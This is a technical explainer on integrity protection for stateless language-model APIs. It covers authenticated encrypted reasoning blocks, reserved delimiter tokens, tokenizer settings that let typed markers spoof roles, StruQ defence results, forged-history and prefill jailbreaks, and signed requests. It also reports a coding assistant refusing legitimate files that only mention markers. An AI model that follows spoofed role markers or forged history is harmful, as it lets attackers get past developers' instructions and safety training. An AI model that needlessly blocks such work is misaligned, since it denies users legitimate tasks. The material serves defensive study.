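# Integrity checks for stateless language-model APIs: authenticated reasoning blocks, encrypted tool results, delimiter tokens and replay protection

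## How a stateless model API rebuilds a conversation, and what it needs to verify

A language-model API lets a program, the client, send text to a model and get the model's output back. The model runs on the servers of a provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. These APIs are usually stateless, meaning that the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests. The client keeps the record instead and sends the whole history every time, which is why the model in a chat window seems to remember what came before. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, and OpenAI calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless".

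By the second request, the history that the client sends includes text the provider's model wrote, and perhaps results from tools the provider ran. The client could have edited any of it. Integrity checks let the provider determine which parts of the history came from its own systems, whether anyone has altered them, and whether they belong where the client has put them.

### One task, two requests

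Suppose a developer has built a coding agent, a program that lets a model work on files with tools. A user asks it to fix a failing test in test_auth.py. (Anthropic's documentation uses nearly the same task.) The client's first request contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the definition of a read_file tool, and the user's message.

The model's response has two parts. The first is a reasoning block, which Anthropic calls a thinking block. It is a unit of the model's intermediate reasoning that the API returns separately from the answer. Here it contains little more than the conclusion that the model needs to see the test before it can say anything useful. The second part is a tool call, a small structured object containing the tool's name, read_file, the file's path and a unique identifier. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model can only emit the call;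 other software has to carry it out. The first request is then over, and the server keeps nothing of the conversation.

The client adds the reasoning block and the tool call to its stored history and reads the file from the user's disk. It then puts the contents in a tool result with the same identifier as the call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, this identifier matches the result to its call. The second request contains, in order, the system prompt, tool definition, user's message, reasoning block, tool call and tool result. The model now has the file's contents and answers with a corrected line. If the user writes back, a third request will contain everything so far plus the new message. Resubmission means sending back content that the API returned earlier, and a block's prefix is everything before it in the request.

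Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, works this way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which the model calls a shell tool to read a README file. Codex then sends its five original input items again, followed by a reasoning item, the function call and the function's output. The reasoning item holds a short readable summary and a long field of encrypted content that Codex stores and returns but cannot read.

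The history grows with every round. If each round adds *d* tokens, then *n* requests transmit *d* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, so a hundred tool calls produce about fifty times the traffic of sending each piece once. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth but argues that the network load is small compared with the work of running the model. The server can reuse its earlier computation as long as the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one.

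A client may often leave the reasoning out when no tools are in use. During a tool call, the reasoning is worth keeping because the model is still partway through an answer. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, when the client included the reasoning items. Anthropic requires clients to return reasoning blocks unchanged during tool use.

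### From a list of messages to one sequence

Before the model can process a request, the server must convert the structured list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that each point to an entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. The rule for this conversion is called the chat template. The template also marks each message with a role, a label that indicates whose message it is and how much weight the model should give it. Reserved vocabulary entries, called delimiter tokens, can mark the boundaries.

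Bolin explains that OpenAI's Responses API ranks roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant (the model itself). The prompt begins with a system message, followed by the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the client's list of items. The server sets the order of the first three parts but writes only the system message; the client supplies the rest. Names vary between providers; in Anthropic's API, for example, the developer writes the system prompt.

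Anthropic's *Thinking* describes an extra step for encrypted reasoning, in which the server decrypts the block to recover the original reasoning and puts it into the prompt. The block's readable text field may be empty, and the server ignores anything the client writes there. After this step, the recovered reasoning, the user's input and the contents of test_auth.py are all in the same token sequence. Tokens carry no proof of where they came from, so the server must do any cryptographic check earlier, while the blocks are still separate.

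### Who wrote what

The table lists the parts of the second request, with web search added as an example of a tool the provider runs itself. If the server checked nothing, the client could change any of them.

| Part of the request | Who wrote it | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Place the model's old reasoning under instructions it never had |
| Tool definitions | Developer | Give an earlier tool call a different meaning |
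| User's message | User | Make the reasoning appear to address another task |
| Reasoning block | Model | Have the model continue from conclusions it did not reach |
| Tool call | Model | Make the model appear to have asked for another file |
| Contents of test_auth.py | Client-run tool | Have the model diagnose code that does not exist |
| Web search results | Provider-run tool | Pass off an invented page as one the provider found |

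Not all of these changes are forgeries. The developer is entitled to write the system prompt, and on the first request the provider has nothing to compare it with. Later, the provider can only check whether the prompt is still the one the model had when it did its reasoning. The provider can't verify the contents of test_auth.py at all, because only the client's computer opened the file. Web search is different because Anthropic runs that tool on its own servers and the developer never constructs the result. But Anthropic still sends the result to the client with the rest of the response, and the client sends it back.

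Anthropic explicitly allows developers to write earlier assistant messages themselves, so visible text under the assistant role may not have come from the model. Requiring proof of origin for every message would break this permitted use.

### Why the client holds the state

A provider could avoid much of this by keeping the conversation on its own servers, but many requests do not work that way, for several reasons. One is storage. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding the cost of storing reasoning among the main functions of the encrypted design. Another is data-retention rules. OpenAI sells an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI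 also overrides any request from such a customer to store a response. Encrypted reasoning suits this arrangement because the server can decrypt a block in memory, use it and discard it. Bolin notes that OpenAI keeps these customers' decryption keys but not their data. Client-held state also lets any machine with the right key take the next request without first finding the machine that served the last one. Anthropic's blocks from most models even work across its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Retention rules cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, requires 30 days of data retention, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, yet its clients still carry the history by default. Since the same month, Anthropic has offered a server-side alternative in beta, called message threads, but a thread expires five minutes after its last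 request.

### Tags, signatures and encryption

The basic tool for recognising one's own data is the message authentication code, or MAC. It is a short tag that the issuer computes from the data and a secret key:

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

Here *m* is the data, *k* the key and *t* the tag. The provider sends *m* and *t* to the client. When the client returns them, the provider recomputes the tag from the returned *m* and compares it with the returned *t*. A client that changes even one character of *m* needs a new tag, and without the key it can only guess. Each guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

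A digital signature does a similar job with two keys. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. Signatures are the right tool when strangers need to check something, such as when a computer verifies a software update. A MAC uses the same key to make and check the tag, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. This is not a drawback when a provider checks its own blocks, because the provider is both issuer and checker.

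Neither tool hides anything. If the provider also wants the client to carry the reasoning without reading it, it can use authenticated encryption with associated data, or AEAD. The encryption step takes the key *k*, a number *n* that should never repeat under that key (a nonce), some associated data *a* and the message *m*, and produces a ciphertext *c* and a tag *t*:

(*c*, *t*) = Encrypt(*k*, *n*, *a*, *m*)

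Decryption takes *k*, *n*, *a*, *c* and *t*, and returns either the message or an error. The associated data stays unencrypted, but it must exactly match the data used during encryption. Suppose the provider encrypts the reasoning about test_auth.py with "account 17" as associated data, and someone copies the block and sends it from account 18. The server identifies the calling account from the login credentials and supplies "account 18" as the associated data, so decryption fails. Context binding means making a block verify only with the conversation, model or account it was issued for. It covers only what the issuer included, so if the provider had left the account out of the associated data, the copied block would have decrypted successfully.

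Such copying is a replay, the reuse of a validly issued block at a time or in a place its issuer did not intend. The attacker does not need to break any cryptography, because the copied block includes the valid tag that the provider made. The nonce does not prevent replay either. It keeps two encryptions under the same key from interfering with each other, but it does not record whether anyone has already used the block.

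Anthropic returns its encrypted reasoning in a field named "signature", which it uses to verify that Claude, its model, generated the reasoning. Despite the field's name, this need not involve a public-key signature. Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, tested a 64-byte part of the field and found no apparent signature. He found a set of opaque parts that authenticate one another, with 12-byte starting values that suggest GCM or ChaCha, which are associated with two common forms of AEAD. Panfilov and colleagues also describe the major providers' blocks as AEAD envelopes, each with a header, a nonce, a tag and the ciphertext. Both accounts are reconstructions from outside, as no provider had published a detailed description of its mechanism by July 2026.

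### The questions a check can answer

In the coding example, a provider might have at least six questions about the returned reasoning. A check can answer one of them without answering another, so it is too vague to say only that a block "verifies".

1. Who issued this? A valid tag shows that a holder of the key made the block. If the provider uses one key for everything, the tag alone does not show which model wrote the reasoning or which customer received it.
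2. Has anyone altered it? The same tag answers this, but only for the data it covers. Green could not change the opaque parts of Anthropic's block, nor swap in parts from another block, but he could change everything else. A tag on the reasoning does nothing for the tool call beside it.
3. Who may read it? Encryption keeps the reasoning from the client. It cannot keep it from the model, which has to read the decrypted text in order to continue, so secrecy also depends on what the model then writes.
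4. Does it belong in this conversation, with this model and this account? A genuine block can turn up behind a different system prompt. Anthropic gives this as the reason for its check on the prefix: reasoning from one set of instructions should not be open to replay under another, possibly hostile, set. The model and the account are separate matters, and a block may pass on one and fail on another.
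5. Are the blocks in order, and are they all there? Each of ten blocks can be genuine while the client has dropped the fifth or exchanged two others. A provider can guard against this by linking each block to its predecessor. Anthropic does so on some recent models, where a client may remove reasoning from the start of the history but not from the middle.
6. Is it current? The property at stake is freshness, meaning that a valid item has neither been used already nor been superseded. Say the user edits test_auth.py, and the client then sends the old second request again, complete with the old file. Every block is genuine and in its proper place. A server with no record of the first sending has little to compare the second with.

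The six answers don't establish that the content is true. Suppose the client returns a doctored copy of test_auth.py, and the model reasons from it to a sensible diagnosis of the wrong code. The provider encrypts this reasoning and attaches a valid tag. When the client sends the block back in the next request, it is still the model's own unaltered work, in its original conversation and directly after the prefix that produced it, but the diagnosis is wrong. Reasoning that contains the model's own mistake would also get a valid tag.

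Integrity checks also don't make the content safe. A web page can contain instructions planted for any model that reads it, and the provider's own search tool may fetch that page. A tag on the search result would then confirm that the tool returned that text, including the planted instructions, and that the client didn't change it.

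## Reserved tokens mark who is speaking, 2023–2024

After the chat template turns a request into tokens, only the markers between messages reliably show who wrote what. If anything other than the template can produce those markers, the checks on the structured request lose much of their value.

### Typed roles and ChatML

Early chat systems often wrote the roles as ordinary text. Of two open models from 2023, Vicuna used the labels `USER:` and `ASSISTANT:`, and Alpaca used headings that began with `###`. Anyone whose text ended up in the prompt could type the same characters. Suppose test_auth.py, the file in the coding example, contains a copy of the user's heading with a new request below it. When the agent reads the file, the template puts its contents into the sequence, and the copied heading becomes the same tokens as a real one.

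OpenAI addressed this with ChatML (Chat Markup Language), released alongside the ChatGPT API at the start of March 2023. *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023) reproduced its opening example on 2 March. OpenAI later removed the documentation from its code repository, but *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023), posted that December, preserves a copy. A ChatML conversation is a sequence of messages, each with a header and contents. The header identifies the author, and OpenAI planned to add other metadata later. One reserved token marks the start of a message and another marks its end.

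The document shows two ways to write such a conversation. The first is a list in which each marker is a separate object labelled as a token, and everything else is plain text. The second puts the whole conversation in one string, with the markers written as ordinary characters. OpenAI called this the "unsafe raw string" format because user input containing the marker characters could inject messages, "similar to SQL injections".

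Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. A program that builds an SQL command by pasting in a visitor's text may run commands that the visitor wrote. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same fault back to payphones. The telephone network used a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so people could use it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Programmers fixed the database fault in a similar way, by passing the command and the data as separate arguments.

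A language model has no separate channel for control signals, so it receives message contents in-band, in the same token sequence as the role markers. Reserved tokens substitute for a separate channel. The role markers stay in the shared sequence, but they are encoded as tokens that callers cannot produce by writing text in a message.

OpenAI said it hoped to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", since the model could tell which instructions came from the developer and which from the user. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that it had so far trained its models on only a few system messages, and that they attended much more to user messages. A marker can show where text came from, but how much weight the model gives to that depends on training.

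The safe form was also slow to become standard. Microsoft, which offered OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, documented a preview in which developers wrote a ChatML prompt as one string, including the markers. Developers had to keep marker characters out of any user text they added to that string. Mistral AI, a French model developer, at first encoded its instruction markers as ordinary text, which probably took three tokens per marker. It later replaced them with reserved tokens, citing efficiency and resistance to injection.

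### One string, two encodings

A tokenizer is a program that converts text to tokens. Most of its vocabulary is frequent byte sequences that a statistical procedure found in a large body of text. Developers add the reserved tokens separately. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen-7B models, explains that reserved tokens should in theory never occur in input text, and that their written forms exist only "for ease of reference".

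The same characters can therefore have two encodings. bartowski, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed both for the ChatML start marker when he proposed a correction to a model from the company 01.AI. As a reserved token, the marker has the identifier 6. As ordinary text, it becomes six tokens:

59666, 59705, 622, 59593, 5858, 46826

These stand for `<`, `|`, `im`, `_`, `start` and `|>`.

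Say the coding agent runs on this model, and test_auth.py contains the marker for an innocent reason, such as a test of a program that reads ChatML. The template builds the message that carries the file as follows:

[6] + encode(role) + encode(newline) + encode(contents) + [end token]

The template adds the identifier 6 directly, while the copy of the marker inside the file becomes the six tokens above, within encode(contents). The two markers look identical if someone converts the sequence back to text, but they are different inputs to the model. Each identifier selects its own list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and the embedding for 6 is separate from the embeddings for those six tokens.

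bartowski came across the two encodings through a bug that ran in the opposite direction. The model's configuration did not declare the start marker as reserved, so a version of the model converted to another file format broke the template's own markers into six pieces. The model's answers got worse. With the declaration in place, the marker became token 6 again. The model had learned to rely on that one token, and the right characters in six pieces were a poor replacement.

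The guarantee requires that encoding any piece of content in the request produces no reserved tokens. Every reserved token in the sequence then comes from the template, and the number of start tokens equals the number of messages. The role name after a start token is usually an ordinary word such as "user" (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*). That word can safely appear elsewhere, because it assigns a role only directly after a real start token.

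If the rule fails for even one string, two different requests can produce the same token sequence. For example, a request with a single tool result could produce the same tokens as a request with a tool result followed by a user message. Better training would not help the model tell them apart, because its input would be identical in both cases.

### What to do with a marker in someone's text

A tokenizer that finds marker characters in a file or a message can handle them in four ways.

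| Treatment | What happens if test_auth.py contains the marker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The request fails with an error | The agent cannot work on a legitimate file |
| Encode as ordinary text | The model receives several ordinary tokens | The text still resembles a marker |
| Strip | The marker disappears before the model receives the file | The model works from an altered file |
| Parse as the real token | The file creates a message boundary | The guarantee fails |

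By default, tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokenizer, raises an error when text contains a reserved token's marker. A comment in its code, in a copy kept by the bioinformatics project GeneNetwork, warns that reserved tokens "can be used to trick a model". To accept the text, a developer must explicitly either allow reserved tokens or turn off the error. In the code's example, the end-of-document marker becomes token 50256 with the first option and seven ordinary tokens with the second. A copy that the package host Gemfury stored in April 2026 has the same defaults.

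Rejecting text that contains the markers can block legitimate work. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop was using Sourcegraph's coding assistant on a project to learn about language models. The assistant refused his files because they discussed the markers and so contained them. According to the reply on the company's forum, this was a deliberate guard against prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model will read. Encoding the markers as ordinary text avoids such refusals, and torchtune, a library from the PyTorch project for adapting models, does this. An agent that edits code needs to read files as they are, so ordinary text is generally the best of the four treatments.

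By default, Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models, converted markers typed as plain text into real reserved tokens. In August 2024, Willison (2024) demonstrated this in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* by typing the assistant marker of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, into its tokenizer, which returned the reserved token 32001. When he switched on split_special_tokens, a setting available since August 2023, the same characters became six ordinary tokens. Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that parsing markers in input could lead to vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". Karpathy gave a similar example with Meta's Llama 3, whose tokenizer replaced a typed end-of-text marker with the real token 128001. He recommended switching on the split setting and adding the reserved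 tokens in code. A configuration file for a later Qwen model, which a user posted in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*, still has the setting at false.

Qwen's tokenizer originally treated reserved markers in its input as ordinary text, but the developers later made it parse every known marker by default. Qwen's note on tokenization shows the difference with a line of code that prints the end-of-document marker. The line becomes eight ordinary tokens if the marker is treated as text, which Qwen calls the correct result, and four tokens if it is parsed, the third being the reserved token 151643. The developers changed the default because the safe behaviour conflicted with what they called unsafe practice in the community and required an extra step from other developers. The code change, Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, includes a comment that injection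 prevention is now off by default. In the same change, Qwen's own chat code explicitly disallows reserved tokens when it encodes the role name, and it adds the message markers as separate tokens. Developers who copied the chat code therefore kept some protection that developers who called the tokenizer directly lost.

A tokenizer setting cannot distinguish a template's markers from identical text in a message once the template has joined them into one string. Keshwani's notes on chat formats include a Hugging Face template that joins the start marker, role, contents and end marker of every message this way. Parsing the string turns any markers in the contents into reserved tokens too, while splitting the markers into ordinary text breaks the template's own, as happened in bartowski's bug. The contents therefore need separate treatment before the join. Willison suggested that the library's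 function for applying chat templates should handle this, but he wanted confirmation. A function that renders one string and then tokenizes it can do so only if it first escapes or removes the markers in the contents.

A misplaced reserved token can also do damage without forging a role. Carlini's *little bobby endoftext* described in 2023 how a model given an end-of-document token started generating unrelated text, as though a new document had begun. He reported this to OpenAI, which was not worried about anyone exploiting it, and he did not consider it much of an exploit either. *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens* (Ding, 2025) reported a more serious case, in which reserved tokens typed into a message could crash vLLM, a common program for serving open models.

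### StruQ and the limits of a clean boundary

Even with a perfect boundary, the model may still follow instructions on the wrong side of it. StruQ, from the University of California, Berkeley, was an early attempt to combine the boundary with training. It divides a query into a prompt, which the developer writes, and data, such as an email or a web page. The attacker knows the format and the prompt but can change only the data. The model should carry out instructions in the prompt and ignore any in the data.

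Chen and colleagues call the first component a secure front end. It replaces each part of Alpaca's text headings with a reserved token: one for the three hash signs, one each for the words "instruction", "input" and "response", and one for the colon. A filter also deletes the written forms of these tokens and any pair of hash signs from the data. It repeats until the text stops changing, because one deletion can create a new match. For instance, removing "ab" from "aabb" leaves another "ab".

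The second component is a specially trained model. Chen and colleagues took two models not yet trained to follow instructions, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained them on a modified version of Alpaca's collection of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. They added an unrelated instruction to the end of the data in a quarter of the examples, and an invented answer and a further instruction, separated by fake delimiters, in the last quarter. Examples without any data stayed as they were. The target answer always answered only the original prompt, so the models learned to ignore instructions in the data section.

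New tokens start without a useful embedding, and the training was too short to learn one from scratch. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each reserved token the embedding of the text it replaced and let training move the two embeddings apart. They report that this made a big difference to answer quality.

The researchers tested Llama and Mistral on 208 examples with an added instruction to print a fixed word. The strongest handwritten attack used the real delimiters to imitate the end of the model's answer and the start of a new prompt. It succeeded 96% of the time against both undefended models and never against the models defended with StruQ. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against the defended models. To measure usefulness, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama won 67.2% of these comparisons without the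 defence and 67.6% with it, while Mistral won 80.0% without it and 78.7% with it.

The reserved tokens may not explain this result. Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time, in which they trained Llama with different mixtures of text and reserved delimiters and kept the filter on throughout.

| Hash signs | Words | Colon | Comparisons won | Highest attack success |
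|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | Text | 66.0% | 1% |
| Text | Reserved | Text | 62.6% | 1% |
| Reserved | Text | Text | 60.2% | 1% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Text | 64.0% | 1% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | 67.6% | 1% |

The attacks used either the real delimiters or close variants of them. With every mixture, they succeeded about 1% of the time, or on two of 208 examples. Chen and colleagues write that the fully reserved version was also more secure in practice, but their numbers don't show it. That version scored 1.6 percentage points higher on usefulness than all-text delimiters, but each score has a standard error of 0.7, so that evidence is not strong either. The mixed formats scored lower than both pure ones.

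The ablation shows that plain text delimiters can work if a filter removes them from the data. But the filter has to alter or delete something the user wrote, and pairs of hash signs are common in headings and code. Reserved tokens avoid this problem because a system can encode any marker it finds in the data as ordinary text, which leaves the data unchanged. The experiment could not measure this advantage, and StruQ did not use it, since it filtered hash signs anyway.

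Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without the filter, attacks using the real delimiters would have worked even with reserved tokens. They also tested BIPIA, a defence by Yi and colleagues that trains a model on special delimiters around the data but has no front end to keep those delimiters out of the data. Attacks with the real delimiters succeeded against BIPIA 23% of the time on StruQ's test examples. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing front end, although the two systems also differed in their training data and starting models.

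StruQ was much weaker against attacks automatically optimised for each example. One method, which uses a second language model to rewrite the injected text, succeeded 9% of the time against the defended Llama and 36% against the defended Mistral. Another, which uses the target model's gradients to search for effective strings, succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral. Both methods need over 100 times as much computing as handwritten attacks, and the gradient method also requires access to the model's internals. Neither depends on forging a delimiter, because the model follows the injected text even when it is correctly marked as data.

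Later in 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea from two levels to several in their instruction hierarchy, which covers system messages, user messages and tool output. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. In 2026, Edelman and colleagues described reserved tokens that content cannot produce as the standard design, but found that text resembling a marker still fools current models. They cite a study of several open models by Zhan and colleagues, in which forged markers worked less well when they were not tokenized as the real reserved tokens, so blocking those tokens still removes the stronger version of the attack.

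### Why an authenticated block depends on the tokenizer

A provider that authenticates its reasoning blocks needs both a MAC to protect the structured request and reserved tokens to protect the token sequence that the server makes from it.

Suppose the provider's template puts one reserved token before the model's earlier reasoning and another after it. When a client returns the genuine block about test_auth.py, the server verifies the tag, decrypts the reasoning, encodes it and adds the two markers. Another request has no reasoning block, but one of its messages contains invented reasoning between written copies of those markers. If the tokenizer parses markers in message content, the invented passage reaches the model inside real reasoning markers. The verification code works correctly on both requests, but the second contains no block for it to verify.

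The tag establishes that every reasoning block *in the request* came from the provider. The model's answer depends on whether every passage marked as reasoning *in the sequence* came from the provider, and the tag establishes this only if each reasoning marker in the sequence corresponds to a block that passed the check. A stronger tag or a longer key would not ensure that correspondence.

Tool calls raise the same problem. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document about how its models should behave, describes a message format in which reserved tokens mark the role, the recipient (such as a Python tool) and the start of the contents. Content that could produce those tokens could pose as the model's own call to the tool. The document also states that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it, but content that could produce the tokens could forge the role too.

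Text that has passed the cryptographic check needs the same careful encoding as other text. While reasoning about test_auth.py, the model might quote the line that contains the marker. The provider then encrypts the reasoning, including the quotation, and attaches a valid tag. If the server later decrypts that text and parses the marker as a reserved token, the quotation could end the reasoning section early and open a new message, even though nobody has altered the block. A genuine result from the provider's search tool could do the same if the web page contained a marker. The server can avoid this by encoding all recovered text with reserved tokens disallowed, or by storing the original token identifiers inside the encrypted block.

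Reserved tokens cannot replace the tag either. The template adds real markers around whatever role and content the client submits, so a message the client invents and labels as the assistant's gets the same markers as one the model wrote.

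## Forged conversation histories and proposals to sign them, 2023–2026

Suppose the client in the coding example adds a message the model never wrote, in which the assistant reports that it ran the whole test suite and found one failure. If the client labels the message as the assistant's, the template gives it genuine markers, so a tokenizer that blocks forged markers won't stop it.

The forger could be the client, a person who can only type into a chat window, an application between the user and the provider, or someone with access to the database where an application stores its chats. Researchers have studied all four, and a defence against one may not stop another.

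### What invented history did to earlier models

An API client can forge a conversation history by writing it directly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case of an attacker using a chat website, who has to write a fake conversation inside a single user message and get the model to treat it as real earlier turns. They assumed that the attacker did not know the model's reserved tokens and that the provider might filter those tokens anyway. They used a second language model to search for other ways of laying out a conversation that the target would accept.

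To measure success, they took a genuine conversation, planted a second one in a user message, and asked the model to repeat its own last reply. They scored the answer *a* against a reply *m* by the share of the reply's tokens that it contained:

*S*(*a*, *m*) = |tokens(*a*) ∩ tokens(*m*)| / |tokens(*m*)|

An attempt counted as a success if the score was above 50% for the planted reply and below 50% for the genuine one. Wei and colleagues then planted conversations in which the assistant had accepted a request or already answered similar ones. Combined with existing jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its safety training), these conversations produced disallowed content in up to 98% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 97% on Llama 2 and 86% on Llama 3. An API client attacking the same models would not have needed the search. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures are now mainly of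 historical interest.

Microsoft's post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes an attack in which the client invents earlier turns that lead up to a forbidden request, and the model carries on as though it had taken part in them. Microsoft found that this worked against most leading systems of the time, without the automated optimisation that many other attacks need. The paper behind the post, which has the same title and year, covers both open and proprietary models. GBHackers' *New Context Compliance Exploit Jailbreaks Major AI Models* traces the weakness to the common practice of relying on the client's copy of the conversation. A provider can address this weakness by storing the history itself, or by keeping the API stateless and signing what it sends out.

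In *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) suggest why forged replies might work. They attacked an image-generating preview version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by putting harmful instructions in a message under the model's role, followed by a harmless user message. They argue that safety training mostly consists of harmful requests from users, so models learn to check the user's messages but not their own. The explanation is plausible, but the paper gives little evidence for it. They claim in the abstract that the attack has a much higher success rate than attacks through the user's message, but the results are a few sample images with no success rates, and the conclusion reads "Work in progress". A proper test would put the same words under each role and compare how often the model refuses.

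Some newer models seem to resist false claims planted in their history but usually accept them when the current message tells them to. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) reports results for Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. When a forged history showed the model stating a falsehood, Gemini accepted the falsehood in 0.1% of its later responses and GLM in 2.5%. When the user's current message told the model to accept it, the rates were 94.0% and 84.2%.

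This is not a retest of the jailbreaks, because the falsehoods included errors in elementary arithmetic, which a model can recognise no matter who seems to have written them, while a forged promise to help with a forbidden task contains no factual error to notice. There is also evidence that forged history strengthens other attacks. Giovanny and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaya and colleagues of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites in total. Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history without an integrity check, and forging it made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

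### Prefill, and why Claude 4.6 refuses it

A client can also write the start of the model's next reply, which is called prefill. The client ends its list of messages with one under the assistant role, the template leaves that message open, and the model continues from the client's last word. Ordinarily, the model produces output *y* with probability P(*y* | *h*), where *h* is the history. With a prefill *p*, that probability becomes P(*y* | *h*, *p*). The model can change direction after *p*, but it cannot choose a different opening. An attacker can use the opening to make the model appear to have already agreed.

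Most developers had more ordinary reasons for using prefilling, such as controlling the output format. If the prefill is an opening bracket, the model is likely to continue with a JSON list instead of starting with an introductory sentence that the program reading the output can't parse. ProAndMax's *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* gives the example of extracting a name from a text. The prefill contains the start of a JSON record, up to the quotation mark before the name, and the model only has to fill in the rest.

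Anthropic stopped accepting prefill with Claude 4.6. That model, its successors and Claude Mythos Preview return an error if the last message is from the assistant. Earlier models still accept prefill, but only with thinking turned off. In the forum thread *Discourse AI*, a user whose chatbot had worked with Claude 4.5 asked about a new error that ended, "The conversation must end with a user message." ProAndMax complained that there had been no deprecation period.

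The replacements depend on what the prefill was for.

| Purpose of the prefill | Replacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Start a JSON record or list | Structured outputs, which hold the answer to a specified format | Controls the format, not the exact opening words |
| Fix the opening words or the style | An instruction in the system prompt | The model may not follow it exactly |
| Resume an answer that ran out of tokens | Send the partial answer back and add a user message | The model starts a new message and may repeat itself |

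Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 recommends using the system prompt instead of prefill. ProAndMax wrote a small library that automatically turns the prefill into an instruction to begin the answer with that text. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes another fix in Agno, a framework for building agents. If a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model does not support prefill, Agno adds a user message after it. The request then works, but the model replies to the new message instead of completing the old one.

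Anthropic's documentation on thinking states the rule without giving a reason. Anthropic may have wanted to prevent jailbreaks. It may also have wanted to protect the reasoning step, since an opening written by the client would commit the model to an answer before it had done any reasoning. The restrictions on forced tool use, in which the client requires the model to call a tool, fit this second explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models also do not support forced tool use. Where Anthropic still allows it, the response starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning block.

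The rule offers very little defence against forgery because it applies only to the final message. A client can still invent any assistant message that has a user message after it, and the forged histories in Duan and Qian's study all had that form.

### Shield

The first proposal to sign these messages came from a different concern. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, assumed that the user and the provider were honest and that the application between them might not be. Their main example is an online shop with a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models. A user asks the chatbot to compare two products. The application finds the product names in the query, looks them up in its database and builds a longer prompt for the model. It can also process the model's response before showing it to the user:

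*P*ᴀ = α(*P*ᴜ, *g*(*f*(*P*ᴜ)))

*R*ᴀ = β(*R*ʟ)

The user's query is *P*ᴜ. *f* extracts the product names, *g* looks them up, and α combines everything into the application's prompt, *P*ᴀ. The model's response is *R*ʟ, which β turns into *R*ᴀ, the version the user sees. Because the provider never sees *P*ᴜ and the user never sees *R*ʟ, a dishonest shop can change either without anyone noticing.

The researchers tried this with 50 queries about fruit, drinks, food, snacks and books. The shop wanted the chatbot to favour one product, so the researchers read the answers themselves and counted how many favoured it.

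| What the application changed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0% |
| The user's query | 62% | 99% |
| The system prompt | 97% | 100% |
| The model's response | 83% | 80% |

Both models are obsolete, but a better model would not remove the problem. A model that follows instructions well will also follow the shop's instructions, and a shop that controls the display can show the user any answer. A compromised database causes a similar problem even if the shop is honest, because false product information goes into the prompt with the query.

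The defence, called Shield, uses a public-key signature scheme known as RSA-FDH. The signer has a private number *d* and publishes two others, *N* and *e*. A hash function *H* first turns the message *m* into a number spread over the full range up to *N*. The signature is

σ = *H*(*m*)^*d* mod *N*

and anyone can verify it by checking that σ^*e* mod *N* equals *H*(*m*). A MAC would fit badly here, because the provider would need a separate shared secret with every user. The protection works in four steps:

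1. The user signs the query. The application can read it but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.
2. The provider verifies the signature and so learns what the user really asked.
3. A language model judges whether the application's prompt is an attack on that query.
4. The provider signs the response, and the user verifies that it came from the model and that the application has not altered it.

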